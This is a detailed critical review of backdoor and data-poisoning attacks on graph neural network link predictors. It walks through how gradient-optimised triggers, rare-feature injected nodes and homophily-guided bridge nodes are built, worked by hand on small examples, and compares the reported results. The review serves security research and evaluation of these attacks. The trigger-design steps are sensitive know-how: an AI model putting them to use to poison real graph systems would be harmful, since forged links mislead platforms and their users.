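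Poisoning rates need the most care because papers divide by different totals. In graph classification, Zhang and colleagues use the share of training graphs that the attacker alters. Sun and colleagues divide the number of poisoned pairs by the number of nodes, while *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* divides by the number of existing links in the training set. On Cora, a rate of 1% means 27 pairs when dividing by nodes and 46 when dividing by training links. On CS, a denser academic graph for which Sun and colleagues list 18,333 nodes and 327,576 edges, it means 183 pairs and about 2,800, respectively.

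Chen and colleagues report separate ratios for trigger size, poisoning and nodes. Attacks also differ in how many nodes they add. Sun and colleagues connect all their poisoned pairs to a single new node, whereas the homophily-guided attack adds a new node for every pair.

Sun and colleagues compare their results at a poisoning rate of 1% with those of Zheng and colleagues at 10%. On Cora, the difference in the number of poisoned pairs could be tenfold or seventeenfold, because Zheng and colleagues give their rate as 0.1 without a denominator. That rate would be 271 pairs if they divided by nodes and about 461 if they divided by training edges.

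## How does a gradient-optimised trigger make a model predict a false link?

Link-Backdoor, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, was the first backdoor attack on link prediction in a static graph. The attacker joins two unconnected nodes to a pair of new nodes and uses the model's gradients to choose the new nodes' links and features. Later papers on static-graph attacks use Link-Backdoor as their baseline.

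A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters, but an attacker can hold the parameters fixed and adjust the graph. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018) did this in an evasion attack, changing a few links to make a trained graph auto-encoder mispredict. Link-Backdoor uses gradients to design a trigger, and the victim then trains a model on a graph containing that trigger.

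### Building the trigger

The attacker starts with a link predictor trained on clean data and picks a set of unlinked pairs to poison. The attacker then adds two new nodes, S and T, and joins them to each pair by randomly chosen links. The trigger for a pair A and B therefore has four nodes. The attacker may change the features of S and T and any link to either of them, but leaves the original nodes' features and the links between those nodes unchanged.

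Zheng and colleagues allow at most five links per trigger. The four nodes form six pairs, one of which is the target pair, so the limit still allows every other pair to be linked. On Cora, the two injected nodes also have 2,866 feature entries in total. The paper gives no value for its cap on changed features.

The attack loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the ones the attacker wants. To create links, it is

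$$L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (p_n - 1)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of poisoned pairs and $p_n$ is the model's score for pair $n$ with the trigger in place. A pair that scores 0.2 adds 0.64 to the sum, and one that scores 0.9 adds only 0.01.

The attacker then computes the gradient of this loss for every link and feature they are allowed to change. Since a link is either present or absent, they use only the gradient's sign. A negative gradient means that a larger value would lower the loss, so Zheng and colleagues add the link. If the gradient is positive, they remove it. Features follow the same rule:

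$$A^{\text{new}} = F\big(A - \text{sign}(\nabla_A L_{\text{atk}})\big), \qquad X^{\text{new}} = F\big(X - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_X L_{\text{atk}})\big)$$

Here $A$ holds the trigger's links and $X$ holds the injected nodes' features. The function $F$ clips every result to the range 0 to 1, so adding a link that already exists has no effect. The step size $\alpha$ is 1 for binary features, such as those in Cora that record whether a word is present.

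After the update, the attacker labels the poisoned pairs as linked and the victim trains on the altered graph. In the white-box version, the attacker repeats the update at intervals during training, because the best trigger changes with the model's parameters. To use the backdoor later, the attacker connects S and T to the two nodes of a new target pair in the same pattern.

An appendix to the paper derives how the trigger enters the updates of the model's weights, as theoretical support. The derivation shows only that changing the training graph changes the weights, which is true of any edit, including a random one. Only the experiments test whether the change favours the attacker.

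### One update by hand

A smaller trigger with a single injected node, R, shows how the update works. Suppose every node sends out a message, and a node's vector is its own message plus those of its neighbours. A's message is (1, −1), B's is (−1, 1), and neither node has any neighbours yet. The inner product of their vectors is −2, so the model gives the link a probability of 0.12.

R can contain two words. Word 1 adds (0, 2) to its message and word 2 adds (1, 0). R starts at random with both words and a link only to A. Its message is (1, 2), which makes A's vector (2, 1) and leaves B's at (−1, 1). The inner product of the two vectors is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27.

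Adding the link R–B would add R's message to B's vector, which changes the inner product at a rate of (1, 2)·(2, 1) = 4. The other rates are calculated the same way. The loss falls when the inner product rises, so the gradient of the loss has the opposite sign to these rates.

| Entry | Before | Effect on the inner product | Sign of the loss gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link R–A | 1 | +1 | negative | 1 |
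| Link R–B | 0 | +4 | negative | 1 |
| Word 1 in R | 1 | +2 | negative | 1 |
| Word 2 in R | 1 | −1 | positive | 0 |

R now links to both nodes and contains only word 1, so its message is (0, 2). A's vector becomes (1, 1) and B's becomes (−1, 3). Their inner product is 2, and the probability of a link is 0.88.

The attacker uses the gradient to evaluate each change as if it were the only one, then makes all the changes together. That worked here, but in a larger trigger, two changes that help separately can interfere with each other. Repeating the update gives the attacker a chance to correct such mistakes.

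The model in this example predicted the false link after one update to the trigger, without having trained on poisoned data. The optimisation step is therefore in effect an evasion attack on whatever model supplies the gradients. Training on the relabelled pairs then adds a second cause of the false prediction, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures the combined effect.

### Results on five graphs

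Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on four citation graphs (Cora, Cora_ML, Citeseer and Pubmed) and the academic graph CS. The victim models were GAE, VGAE, ARGA, ARVGA and Graph InfoClust (GIC), which also clusters nodes and uses the clusters in training. Each experiment used two injected nodes and a poisoning rate of 10%. They split the links 85:5:10 into training, validation and test sets and averaged the results over five runs, but did not report how much the runs varied.

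Across the 25 combinations of graph and model, the average ASR was 83.03% and the average benign performance drop (BPD) was 4.14 percentage points, but both varied widely between combinations.

GIC was the easiest model to attack and suffered the most damage. Its ASR was above 99% on three of the graphs, but its BPD averaged 9.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the other four models. On Cora_ML, the attack succeeded on every pair, but GIC's AUC fell from 93.5% to about 75.4%. A backdoored model is required to behave normally on clean data. A loss this large violates that requirement, and any routine accuracy check would probably reveal it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the many triggers prevent GIC from clustering the nodes correctly.

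The attack was least successful on CS, where the ASR averaged 63% and fell to 50.61% against the GAE. The averages on the other four graphs ranged from 84% to 91%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to density. By their counts, a node has about 36 links on average in CS and four in Cora, so the trigger's messages are mixed with many more from real neighbours.

Density probably isn't the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also report that Link-Backdoor reached an ASR of only 39.02% against the GAE on Physics, a larger academic graph. By their counts, Physics has about 14 links per node, which makes it much sparser than CS, yet the attack did worse on it.

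A higher poisoning rate did not reliably raise the attack success rate (ASR) either. In tests on VGAE and ARGA, the ASR peaked at a poisoning rate of around 5% to 10% on every graph except CS. The amount of clean pre-training also mattered, because a model that cannot yet predict links well gives poor gradients for designing a trigger.

### Narrow successes

Most forged links barely passed, except against GIC. For the other four models, the average score of a successful link was between about 0.55 and 0.65 in nearly every combination of graph and model, and the highest average was 0.71, for ARGA on Citeseer. If a platform accepted only links that scored above 0.7, most of the successful attacks on these four models would probably fail. Against GIC, successful links averaged 0.98 or more on the three smallest graphs.

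One possible reason is that the poisoned pairs seem to share the same two injected nodes. Zheng and colleagues describe matrices that grow by only two rows in total, and they report that the injected nodes make up about 0.05% of the graph on average, which fits two or three nodes per graph. In their published code, the example command for Cora sets `attalink` to 540, about a tenth of the number of links in Cora. If this is the number of poisoned pairs, S and T could each have up to 1,080 neighbours in a graph of 2,708 nodes.

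Such hubs would be easy to find by sorting the nodes by their number of links. A GCN also scales down messages from well-connected nodes, so S's message to A would be more than ten times weaker than if S were used for only one pair.

### How much does the optimisation add?

Zheng and colleagues compared their trigger with four others to test whether the gradients matter. They trained the victim model the same way on each kind of trigger.

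The random trigger has as many links as Link-Backdoor's, but placed at random, and its injected nodes take their features from nodes already in the graph. A second alternative uses particle swarm optimisation to search for a trigger, moving 200 candidates step by step towards the best ones found so far.

The remaining two come from graph classification. ERB, from Zhang and colleagues, generates a random pattern of links, with the chance of a link between each pair of nodes set here to 80%. GTA, from Xi and colleagues, trains a neural network to generate the trigger. The original version was designed to give triggered graphs similar embeddings to graphs of the attacker's chosen class, an aim with no direct equivalent for a single pair of nodes. Zheng and colleagues adapted both attacks by building each trigger from the two target nodes and other nodes already in the graph.

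| Trigger | ASR against the GAE on Cora | Average ASR, all 25 combinations | Average BPD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERB, adapted | 58.33% | 56% | 4.2 |
| GTA, adapted | 49.55% | 62% | 7.4 |
| Random | 77.38% | 61% | 4.3 |
| Particle swarm | 79.45% | 79% | 4.5 |
| Link-Backdoor | 81.25% | 83% | 4.1 |

Link-Backdoor's optimised trigger beat a random one in all 25 combinations, so the optimisation clearly helps, although its gain against the GAE on Cora was less than four points, which on its own could be chance. The benefit depends heavily on the model attacked. Optimising the trigger raised the average ASR from 36% to 91% against GIC, and from 68% to 81% against the other four models. In those four, the average score of successful links barely changed, from 0.57 with the random trigger to 0.60 with the optimised one.

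Particle swarm optimisation came within four points of Link-Backdoor on average, so gradients are mainly a faster way to find a good trigger. One update on Cora took 0.44 seconds with gradients, 19 seconds with particle swarm optimisation and 30 seconds with GTA. On CS, the times were 17 seconds, 14 minutes and 86 minutes respectively.

The comparison with ERB and GTA is less fair, because both have to use existing nodes while Link-Backdoor adds new ones. Zheng and colleagues also ran Link-Backdoor without injected nodes, and its average ASR was 68.31%, only about six points above GTA. Most of Link-Backdoor's lead over GTA therefore seems to come from the new nodes. A new node has only the links and features that the attacker gave it, so it lacks the existing neighbours and features whose messages would obscure the pattern that the model is supposed to learn.

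### Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

To test the black-box version, Zheng and colleagues used the five models as surrogates for one another. The average ASR fell by only 2.77 points, and it rose for some combinations. On Cora_ML, for example, triggers designed on the GAE, ARGA and ARVGA had ASRs 0.7 to 3.6 points higher against the VGAE than triggers designed on the VGAE itself. GIC was at least as vulnerable to triggers designed on other models as to its own.

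The small loss suggests that an attacker gains little from watching the victim model train and updating the trigger during training. Link-Backdoor is therefore more practical than its white-box version implies, although the attacker still needs the graph. However, all five models are similar. Each uses a two-layer graph convolutional network, and GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA also share the same decoder. Good transfer among them is therefore weak evidence that a trigger would transfer to a model with a different design.

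Zheng and colleagues tested two victim models of a very different kind, DeepWalk and node2vec. Both take random walks through the graph and give similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. A small neural network then predicts links from the vectors. Neither model uses node features, so half of the trigger's design has no effect on them.

| Victim | Graph | ASR | AUC, clean model | AUC after poisoning |
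|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Cora | 52.99% | 87.48% | 62.60% |
| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 46.74% | 87.93% | 66.71% |
| DeepWalk | Pubmed | 43.36% | 86.75% | 74.06% |
| node2vec | Cora | 53.27% | 86.68% | 64.76% |
| node2vec | Citeseer | 44.89% | 85.11% | 74.43% |
| node2vec | Pubmed | 45.21% | 88.48% | 73.95% |

These results are poor evidence of a backdoor, although the paper counts them as successful attacks. The AUC fell by 11 to 25 points, and on Cora both models' AUC ended up closer to chance (50%) than to its clean value. A model this damaged will predict links for many unlinked pairs, with or without a trigger. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' greater dependence on the graph's structure. If all the poisoned pairs share S and T, the damage makes sense, because any walk that reaches S can continue to hundreds of unrelated nodes.

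It is also unclear how the trigger could work on these models after training, because they look up stored vectors. If the experiment recomputed those vectors with the trigger in place, the attack was closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor.

### Hiding links, and comparisons with later attacks

Link-Backdoor cannot hide links, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The injected nodes are a more likely obstacle than the attack loss, since changing the loss's target value from 1 to 0 would make the update select changes that lower the link's score. Joining an injected node to both A and B tends to raise their score. Joining it only to A can lower the score, but it also shifts A's vector, which is used to score A's links with every other node.

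Sun and colleagues object that optimising the trigger takes a lot of computation and that its dense pattern is easy to detect, and later attacks on static graphs use simpler triggers. Both Sun and colleagues and *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* compare their attacks with Link-Backdoor using the ASRs that Zheng and colleagues reported, without running Link-Backdoor again. The homophily-guided experiments also use victims with layers of 128 and 64 units, while most of Link-Backdoor's victims had 32 and 16. Some of the difference in ASR may therefore come from the victims rather than the triggers.

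## Do triggers work without gradients or false labels?

Link-Backdoor relies on a model's gradients to shape the trigger and on false edges to label the poisoned pairs as linked. Sun and colleagues dropped the gradients but kept the false edges, as did the later attack in *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction*. *Clean-label backdoor attack on link prediction task* (Mo, Xu and Xing, 2025) uses gradients but no false edges. No published attack on static link prediction seems to avoid both gradients and false edges.

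### One shared node with rare words

Sun and colleagues add a new node, R, to the graph. They count how many nodes have each feature, set the rarest 1% of features to 1 in R, and leave the rest at 0. R therefore has 14 words on Cora, about as many as an ordinary paper. They then join R to both nodes of every pair they want to poison, and add an edge between the two nodes as the false label. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by joining R to both nodes of a new pair.

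Rare words help because the first layer of a GCN has a separate row of weights for each word, and training changes that row only through nodes that contain the word. A common word's row affects hundreds of real papers, but a rare word's affects very few, so training can fit the rare word's row to the poisoned pairs and leave other predictions almost unchanged.

A simplified calculation shows what the model has to learn. Suppose R adds the same message $m$ to the vectors of A and B. Their inner product becomes

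$$(z_A + m)\cdot(z_B + m) = z_A\cdot z_B + m\cdot(z_A+z_B) + \|m\|^2$$

The last term is the squared length of $m$, which is never negative. If A is (1, −1) and B is (−1, 1), their inner product starts at −2. A short message of (0.5, 0) raises it only to −1.75, which gives a link probability of 0.15. If training lengthens the message to (2, 0), the inner product is 2 and the probability is 0.88. A long enough message will link almost any two nodes that share R, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the final targets before training.

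Sun and colleagues poison the unlinked pairs whose two nodes have the fewest words in total. They reason that a model can pick out R's words more easily when the nodes have few of their own. They also want the pairs to come from a small group of nodes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Cora has 27 poisoned pairs, and eight nodes form 28 pairs, so R might need only eight neighbours. But if many nodes tie for the fewest words, the 27 pairs could involve up to 54 nodes.

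Choosing pairs this way made little difference on Cora and Citeseer, where most nodes have few words anyway. On the larger graphs CS and Physics, it clearly beat random selection.

The first version of the paper, from January 2024, gives these attack success rates (ASRs) on Cora:

| Poisoning rate (share of nodes) | Poisoned pairs | GAE | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 93.66% | 73.38% |
| 0.5% | 14 | 98.40% | 79.46% |
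| 1% | 27 | 99.53% | 89.40% |
| 2% | 54 | 99.06% | 88.58% |
| 5% | 135 | 99.62% | 99.16% |

The 2025 revision has similar figures of 95.39% for the GAE at a rate of 0.2% and 99.00% at 1%. Five pairs are few examples to learn from in a graph with more than 5,000 links, but these results would make sense if the trigger already raised link scores before the model trained on it.

ARVGA resisted the attack best. In the revision, the ASR against it at 1% was 88.16% on Cora, though it was between 93% and 99% on the other three graphs. ARVGA was also the most sensitive to trigger size. With three rare words in R, the ASR on Cora was 94.31% against the GAE and 66.48% against ARVGA. With 72 words, both were above 99%. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues trained ARVGA for the same 200 rounds as the GAE but with a learning rate ten times lower, which gave it less opportunity to learn the trigger.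 That can't be the whole explanation, because ARGA had the same low learning rate and the ASR against it still reached 97.53% with 14 words.

The trigger-size results need some caution because four of the numbers for CS at a trigger size of 2% are identical to those for Citeseer, which looks like a copying error.

### A new node for every pair

The homophily-guided attack, published in September 2025, gives each poisoned pair its own new bridge node. This node links only to A and B, so it becomes their common neighbour. Its words come from nodes near the pair, whereas Sun and colleagues use words that are rare across the whole graph.

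To choose the words, the attacker takes A, B and all their neighbours, and counts how many of these nodes contain each word. If $c_l$ is the count for word $l$, the bridge node includes that word with probability

$$P_l = \max\left(\frac{\log(1+c_l)}{\max_k \log(1+c_k)},\; 0.3\right) \quad \text{if } c_l > 0, \qquad P_l = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The paper works through an example in which A and B have four neighbours each, making ten nodes in all, and the vocabulary has six words:

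| Word | Nodes containing it | $\log(1+c_l)$ | Divided by the largest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.398 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.946 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.609 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.386 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The attacker then draws each of the bridge node's words independently. Word 1 always appears and word 6 never does. Word 5 appears in only one of the ten real nodes but has a 30% chance of appearing in the bridge node. The bridge node gets 3.4 words on average, while the ten real nodes have 2.4.

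The attack also chooses its pairs differently. The attacker trains a surrogate GAE on the clean graph, uses it to score the sampled non-edges, and poisons the pairs with the lowest scores. The attacker needs no gradients to design the trigger but still has to train a model.

The researchers argue that these pairs force the victim model to override what it has learned about which nodes belong together. They also argue that the bridge node makes a poisoned pair "easy to fit", so training needs only small updates. These explanations conflict, because if the bridge node alone is enough to raise the score, the model has little to override. The second explanation fits better with their finding that the trigger worked on most pairs even when they tested it on a clean model.

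### What the experiments show

The researchers attacked the GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA on five graphs, poisoning pairs equal to 1% of the training links. They also ran Sun and colleagues' attack again for comparison. These are the ASRs against the GAE:

| Graph | Links per node | Bridge nodes | Shared node, new run | Shared node, as Sun and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 93.12% | 89.32% | 99.69% |
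| Cora | 4.0 | 91.27% | 87.73% | 99.00% |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 93.62% | 90.67% | not tested |
| CS | 8.9 | 81.57% | 72.86% | 98.36% |
| Physics | 14.4 | 78.61% | 64.67% | 99.94% |

In the new experiments, bridge nodes had the highest ASR for every graph and model. Their average lead over the shared node across the four models was only about two points on the three smaller graphs, but six on CS and twelve on Physics. Poisoning barely affected accuracy on clean data. The largest benign performance drop (BPD) for the bridge-node attack was 1.63 points.

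Link-Backdoor did worse than both, with 77.41% against the GAE on Cora and 33.75% on Physics. The researchers say they compare against the results Zheng and colleagues reported. However, Zheng and colleagues reported 81.25% for Cora and tested only the GAE on Physics, while the new paper gives Physics results for all four models. At least some of these figures must come from a new run.

The new paper's edge counts make density a more convincing explanation for Link-Backdoor's poor results on the larger graphs. By the earlier counts, Physics was much sparser than CS, which was evidence against that explanation. But the new paper lists 81,894 edges for CS, exactly a quarter of the earlier 327,576, which was probably inflated by double counting. With the lower count, CS has about nine links per node and Physics has 14, and Link-Backdoor's original ASRs against the GAE fall as density rises,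 from 81% on Cora to 51% on CS and 39% on Physics. The bridge-node attack shows the same pattern more weakly.

The researchers tested two parts of the design separately on Citeseer. When they gave the bridge nodes random words, the average ASR fell by 10.4 points, to about 83%, so a new common neighbour is enough for most of the attack's success even when its words are random. When they kept the local words but poisoned random pairs, the ASR fell by 2.15 points. This drop is about as large as the variation between runs, although the ASR fell for all four models.

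The 10.4 points may partly reflect the number of words rather than their choice. The random bridge nodes had as many words as an average node, but the formula usually produces more. Suppose a pair in Citeseer and its neighbours total eight nodes with 37 words each, and that 200 words appear once, 30 twice and 12 three times. The formula would then give the bridge node about 136 words on average, nearly four times as many as a real node has. A fair test would give the random bridge nodes as many words as the formula produces.

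The researchers also varied the minimum probability, which is 0.3 by default, and report that the ASR against the GAE rose steadily from 91.50% at a minimum of 0.10 to 93.68% at 0.40. They attribute the rise to the extra words. But a word that appears once has a probability of $1/\log_2(1+c_{\max})$, where $c_{\max}$ is the count of the most common word nearby. A minimum of 0.15 raises that probability only if some word appears in more than 100 of the surrounding nodes, and in Citeseer an average pair and its neighbours total about eight nodes. The rise from 91.50% to 92.15% between minimums of 0.10 and 0.15 is therefore almost certainly chance.

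The researchers also tried replacing the two-layer GCN inside each victim model on Citeseer. The ASR rose to about 97% with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It fell to about 86% with GraphSAGE, which they put down to neighbour sampling diluting the effect of a single bridge node. However, switching to GraphSAGE lowered the ASR by between 7.51 and 7.54 points for all four models, even though individual runs typically varied by two or three points. Independent experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so these results are weak evidence that the attack works on other architectures.

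### Rare words or locally typical ones?

The two attacks use opposite kinds of trigger. Sun and colleagues design R to look unlike every other node, so that the model can easily associate it with a link. The homophily-guided attack makes the new node resemble its neighbours, because link predictors already tend to predict links between similar nodes. Its designers argue that rare words clash with the words around them, and that this makes the shared node less effective on large graphs.

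Their evidence is the new run, in which the shared node's ASR on Physics was 35 points lower than Sun and colleagues had reported. The gap could have other causes. The paper describes the shared-node attack as choosing its pairs at random, but the attack actually chooses nodes with few words. If the new run also used random pairs, it left out a step that matters most on CS and Physics, the two graphs with the largest gaps.

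Random pairs would also turn R into a hub. A poisoning rate of 1% of nodes means 345 pairs on Physics, which could be formed from as few as 27 nodes but would involve nearly 690 if chosen at random. Because a GCN scales down messages from well-connected nodes, R's message to each neighbour would be about five times weaker than with 27 nodes.

The new run also used larger victim models than Sun and colleagues did, and the bridge-node attack poisoned about 2,100 pairs on Physics, roughly six times as many as the shared-node attack does at its default rate. Neither paper reports the experiment that would settle the dispute, which would change only whether the words are rare or local and keep the pairs, the links and the number of words the same.

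The choice also affects how much of a backdoor the model learns. Few real nodes contain R's rare words, so a model can learn to treat those words as a signal without changing its other predictions. Bridge nodes share no fixed set of words, but each links two nodes and resembles their surroundings, as many real common neighbours do. A model that responds to bridge nodes may only be following the ordinary rule that similar nodes with a shared neighbour tend to be linked.

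Local words should be harder to detect. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes looking for nodes whose features don't fit those of their neighbours. This check would probably catch R's rare words but might miss the bridge nodes' words. However, the evidence that bridge nodes are hard to find is thin, consisting mainly of a plot of Citeseer's node embeddings in which they don't form a separate cluster. If bridge nodes contain several times as many words as real nodes, counting words could expose many of them.

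The homophily-guided attack also takes more work to set up. On Physics, it adds about 2,100 nodes, while the shared-node attack adds one. On a social network, each node might need its own account. For every later target, the attacker would also need to know the words used by both endpoints and all their neighbours, whereas R works with the same words for every target.

### Keeping the true labels

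Both of these attacks add a false edge for every poisoned pair, so someone checking the data could notice, for example, a citation between two papers on unrelated subjects. Mo and colleagues' clean-label attack, CL-Link, avoids this by keeping each pair's true link state as its label. It still attaches a small subgraph to the pair as a trigger.

To teach a model that the trigger means "link" without changing any labels, the attacker has to put the trigger on pairs that really are linked. But the model can often predict these links from other evidence, such as common neighbours and similar words, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training loss.

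A false label can push the model towards using the trigger much more strongly than a correct one. For a pair labelled as linked, the gradient of the loss with respect to the inner product is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a link. The gradient is −0.9 for a falsely labelled pair that the model scores at 0.1, but −0.1 for a real link that it scores at 0.9, so the push from the real link is one ninth as strong. That push weakens further as the model gets better at predicting real links.

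The target pair is also harder than the training examples because it may lack the common neighbours and similar words that real linked pairs often have.

Clean-label attacks on other graph models run into the same problem. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that genuine patterns in graphs of the target class overshadow the trigger during training. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) found that the trigger has little importance in the predictions of node classifiers trained with clean labels, so they designed triggers that become important to those predictions.

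Triggers can work without false labels. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia et al., 2025) reports a 100% success rate against GraphSAGE with a method that raises the model's confidence that poisoned nodes belong to the target class.

CL-Link compensates by optimising the trigger nodes' features, using the model's gradients and a measure of how similar the trigger nodes are to nodes already in the graph. Its highest ASR in tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed was 97.69%, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On Cora, that rate is 135 pairs if it is a percentage of nodes, or about 230 if it is a percentage of training links. Either way, it is well above the gradient-free attacks' default of 1%.

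As with Link-Backdoor, the optimised features might produce part of CL-Link's high attack success rate even if the model were never trained on the trigger. True labels make the trigger harder to learn, so CL-Link may depend on these features more than Link-Backdoor does.

### Graphs with text instead of word lists

Both gradient-free attacks assume binary features, such as a list of which words a paper contains. This limits their use on newer systems, where a language model often turns each node's text into a continuous vector. Such a vector has no entry for a single rare word to switch on, so the attacker has to write text that produces a suitable vector.

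Work published in 2026 does this, but against classifiers. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits only the text of selected training nodes, not the graph's links. It uses a surrogate graph model to generate poison text, which either replaces the original text or is appended to it as a short phrase. In *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), the attacker adds subgraphs and trigger phrases to a public graph and also tampers with the text encoder that the victim downloads. No new attack on static link prediction seems to have appeared in 2026.

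Text triggers would probably be harder to use against a link predictor, because the attacker would need the trigger phrase to influence both endpoints and usually can't edit other people's text. Adding a new node linked to both endpoints would avoid that problem, since the attacker writes its text.

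## How much of the attack would succeed on a clean model?

Giving two nodes a new common neighbour tends to raise their link score even in an unpoisoned model, so a trigger that does this may work without any backdoor. Experimenters can test for this effect with a clean-model control, in which they add the same trigger to the input of a model trained on clean data and count how often the model predicts the link.

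### The published control

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* compares its full attack with a version that leaves the training data unchanged and adds the bridge nodes only at prediction time. Across five graphs and four models, poisoning raised the attack success rate by only about 5 to 9 percentage points. The full attack succeeded on 91.27% of pairs against the GAE on Cora, so the bridge nodes alone must have succeeded on roughly 82% to 86%. The same subtraction gives 70% to 74% on Physics.

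Most of these successes needed no poisoned data, so they aren't evidence of a backdoor. The paper nevertheless treats them as a strength and credits the trigger's "robustness and transferability". Poisoning looks more useful if you count failures. On Cora, it cut the attack's failure rate on the GAE from between 14% and 18% of pairs to about 9%, a reduction of a third to a half.

The other attacks on static graphs lack a comparable test. Zheng and colleagues trained the victim on every kind of trigger they compared, and don't report how often any trigger succeeds on a clean model. The lowest poisoning rate Sun and colleagues tried was 0.2%, not zero. Mo and colleagues mention no clean-model control in their abstract, and neither do Chen and colleagues, whose attack is on changing graphs.

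Some existing results give indirect evidence. In the 2025 revision of Sun and colleagues' paper, the ASR against ARVGA on Cora rose from 74.82% with five poisoned pairs to 94.72% with 135. The trigger was the same, so the extra 20 points probably came from training on more poisoned pairs. Against the GAE, the ASR was already 95.39% with five pairs, which leaves open what it would have been with none.

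Zheng and colleagues' results against Graph InfoClust (GIC) are harder to interpret. On Cora, the attack success rate was 34.52% with random triggers and 99.41% with optimised ones. GIC was trained on both types, so training on a trigger was not enough by itself to produce the higher rate. The optimised trigger may have been easier to learn, or it may have been strong enough to fool a clean GIC. Only a test on a clean model could distinguish between these explanations.

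### Why a clean model responds

The usual way of training makes a common neighbour look like very strong evidence of a link. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found that almost none of the random unlinked pairs in standard tests have a common neighbour. Training normally draws its negative examples at random too, so a model sees very few unlinked pairs that share a neighbour, as a pair with a bridge node does.

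Their results on Cora allow a rough estimate of how strongly a common neighbour indicates a link. A predictor that only counts common neighbours had an AUC of 0.7085. If no unlinked pair had a common neighbour, the share $q$ of linked pairs that have one would score higher than every unlinked pair, and the rest would tie. The AUC would then be $q + (1-q)/2$, which makes $q$ about 42%. If 1% of unlinked pairs also have a common neighbour, finding one in a balanced sample raises the odds of a link from 1:1 to about 42:1.

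The effect appears directly in the scores of a small model with one graph convolution, the usual GCN weights and no nonlinearity. If two isolated nodes have the vectors $u = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, their inner product is 0, so the model gives the link between them a probability of 0.50.

Now join both to a bridge node $t$. Counting themselves, $u$ and $v$ have two neighbours each and $t$ has three. Each endpoint therefore keeps half of its own vector and receives $t$ divided by $\sqrt{2 \cdot 3} = \sqrt{6}$:

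$$z_u = \frac{u}{2} + \frac{t}{\sqrt 6}, \qquad z_v = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{t}{\sqrt 6}$$

$$z_u \cdot z_v = \frac{u\cdot v}{4} + \frac{t\cdot(u+v)}{2\sqrt 6} + \frac{\|t\|^2}{6}$$

Suppose the bridge has both nodes' features, so $t = (1,1)$. The first term is 0. The second is 0.41, because the bridge resembles the endpoints, and the third is 0.33, because both endpoints receive the same message. The total is 0.74, which gives a probability of 0.68 without any poisoning or change to the model's weights.

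If the bridge instead has a single rare feature that neither endpoint has, the vectors become $u = (1,0,0)$, $v = (0,1,0)$ and $t = (0,0,1)$. The second term is zero and the third is 1/6, so the probability is 0.54. If poisoned training gives the rare feature a weight of 5, the bridge sends $(0,0,5)$, the third term becomes 25/6, and the probability rises to 0.98. The third term grows with the square of the weight, so a moderate change in one weight has a large effect on the score.

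These two nodes started at the cut-off of 0.5, so any change in the right direction counts as a success. The table adds a harder pair, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, whose inner product starts at −2. Both vectors have a third entry of 0 when the bridge has the rare feature.

| Link probability | Unrelated pair | Dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|
| No bridge | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Bridge (1,1), clean model | 0.68 | 0.46 |
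| Bridge with rare feature, clean model | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Bridge with rare feature, learned weight of 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Even without poisoning, the dissimilar pair comes close to the cut-off. Much of the rise comes from the first term of the formula, where the endpoints' disagreement shrinks from −2 to −0.5 because each endpoint now gives only half its weight to its own vector. Nodes that already have many neighbours would lose much less of their original vectors, so a clean bridge should work less well on them.

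The example supports the suspicion that bridge nodes with local words depend less on poisoning than Sun and colleagues' rare words do. The rare words may have some effect in a clean model, though. The trigger on Cora has 14 of them. Their weights may still be close to their random starting values, and their combined message could be large enough to matter.

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* gives a similar explanation but makes the clean model sound harder to fool. It says the vectors of unlinked nodes tend to be orthogonal or dissimilar, with a link probability close to 0. But orthogonal vectors already give a probability of 0.5, so for those pairs the trigger needs to raise the probability only slightly for the model to predict a link.

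### A score above 0.5 can still rank low

An ASR with a cut-off of 0.5 counts links with predicted probabilities of 0.54 and 0.98 as equal successes, but a system that shows people a short list of suggestions might include only the second link.

Only 5,429 of Cora's 3,665,278 possible pairs are links. To be among the model's 5,429 strongest predictions, a forged link has to outscore about 99.85% of all pairs. You can't tell from a score above 0.5 how many other pairs score higher.

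A common neighbour also looks like weaker evidence of a link in the full graph, which has about 674 unlinked pairs for every linked pair. Odds of 42:1 in a balanced sample become 42:674 in the full graph, a probability of about 6%. A GAE trained on equal numbers of edges and non-edges gives scores that reflect the odds in the balanced sample.

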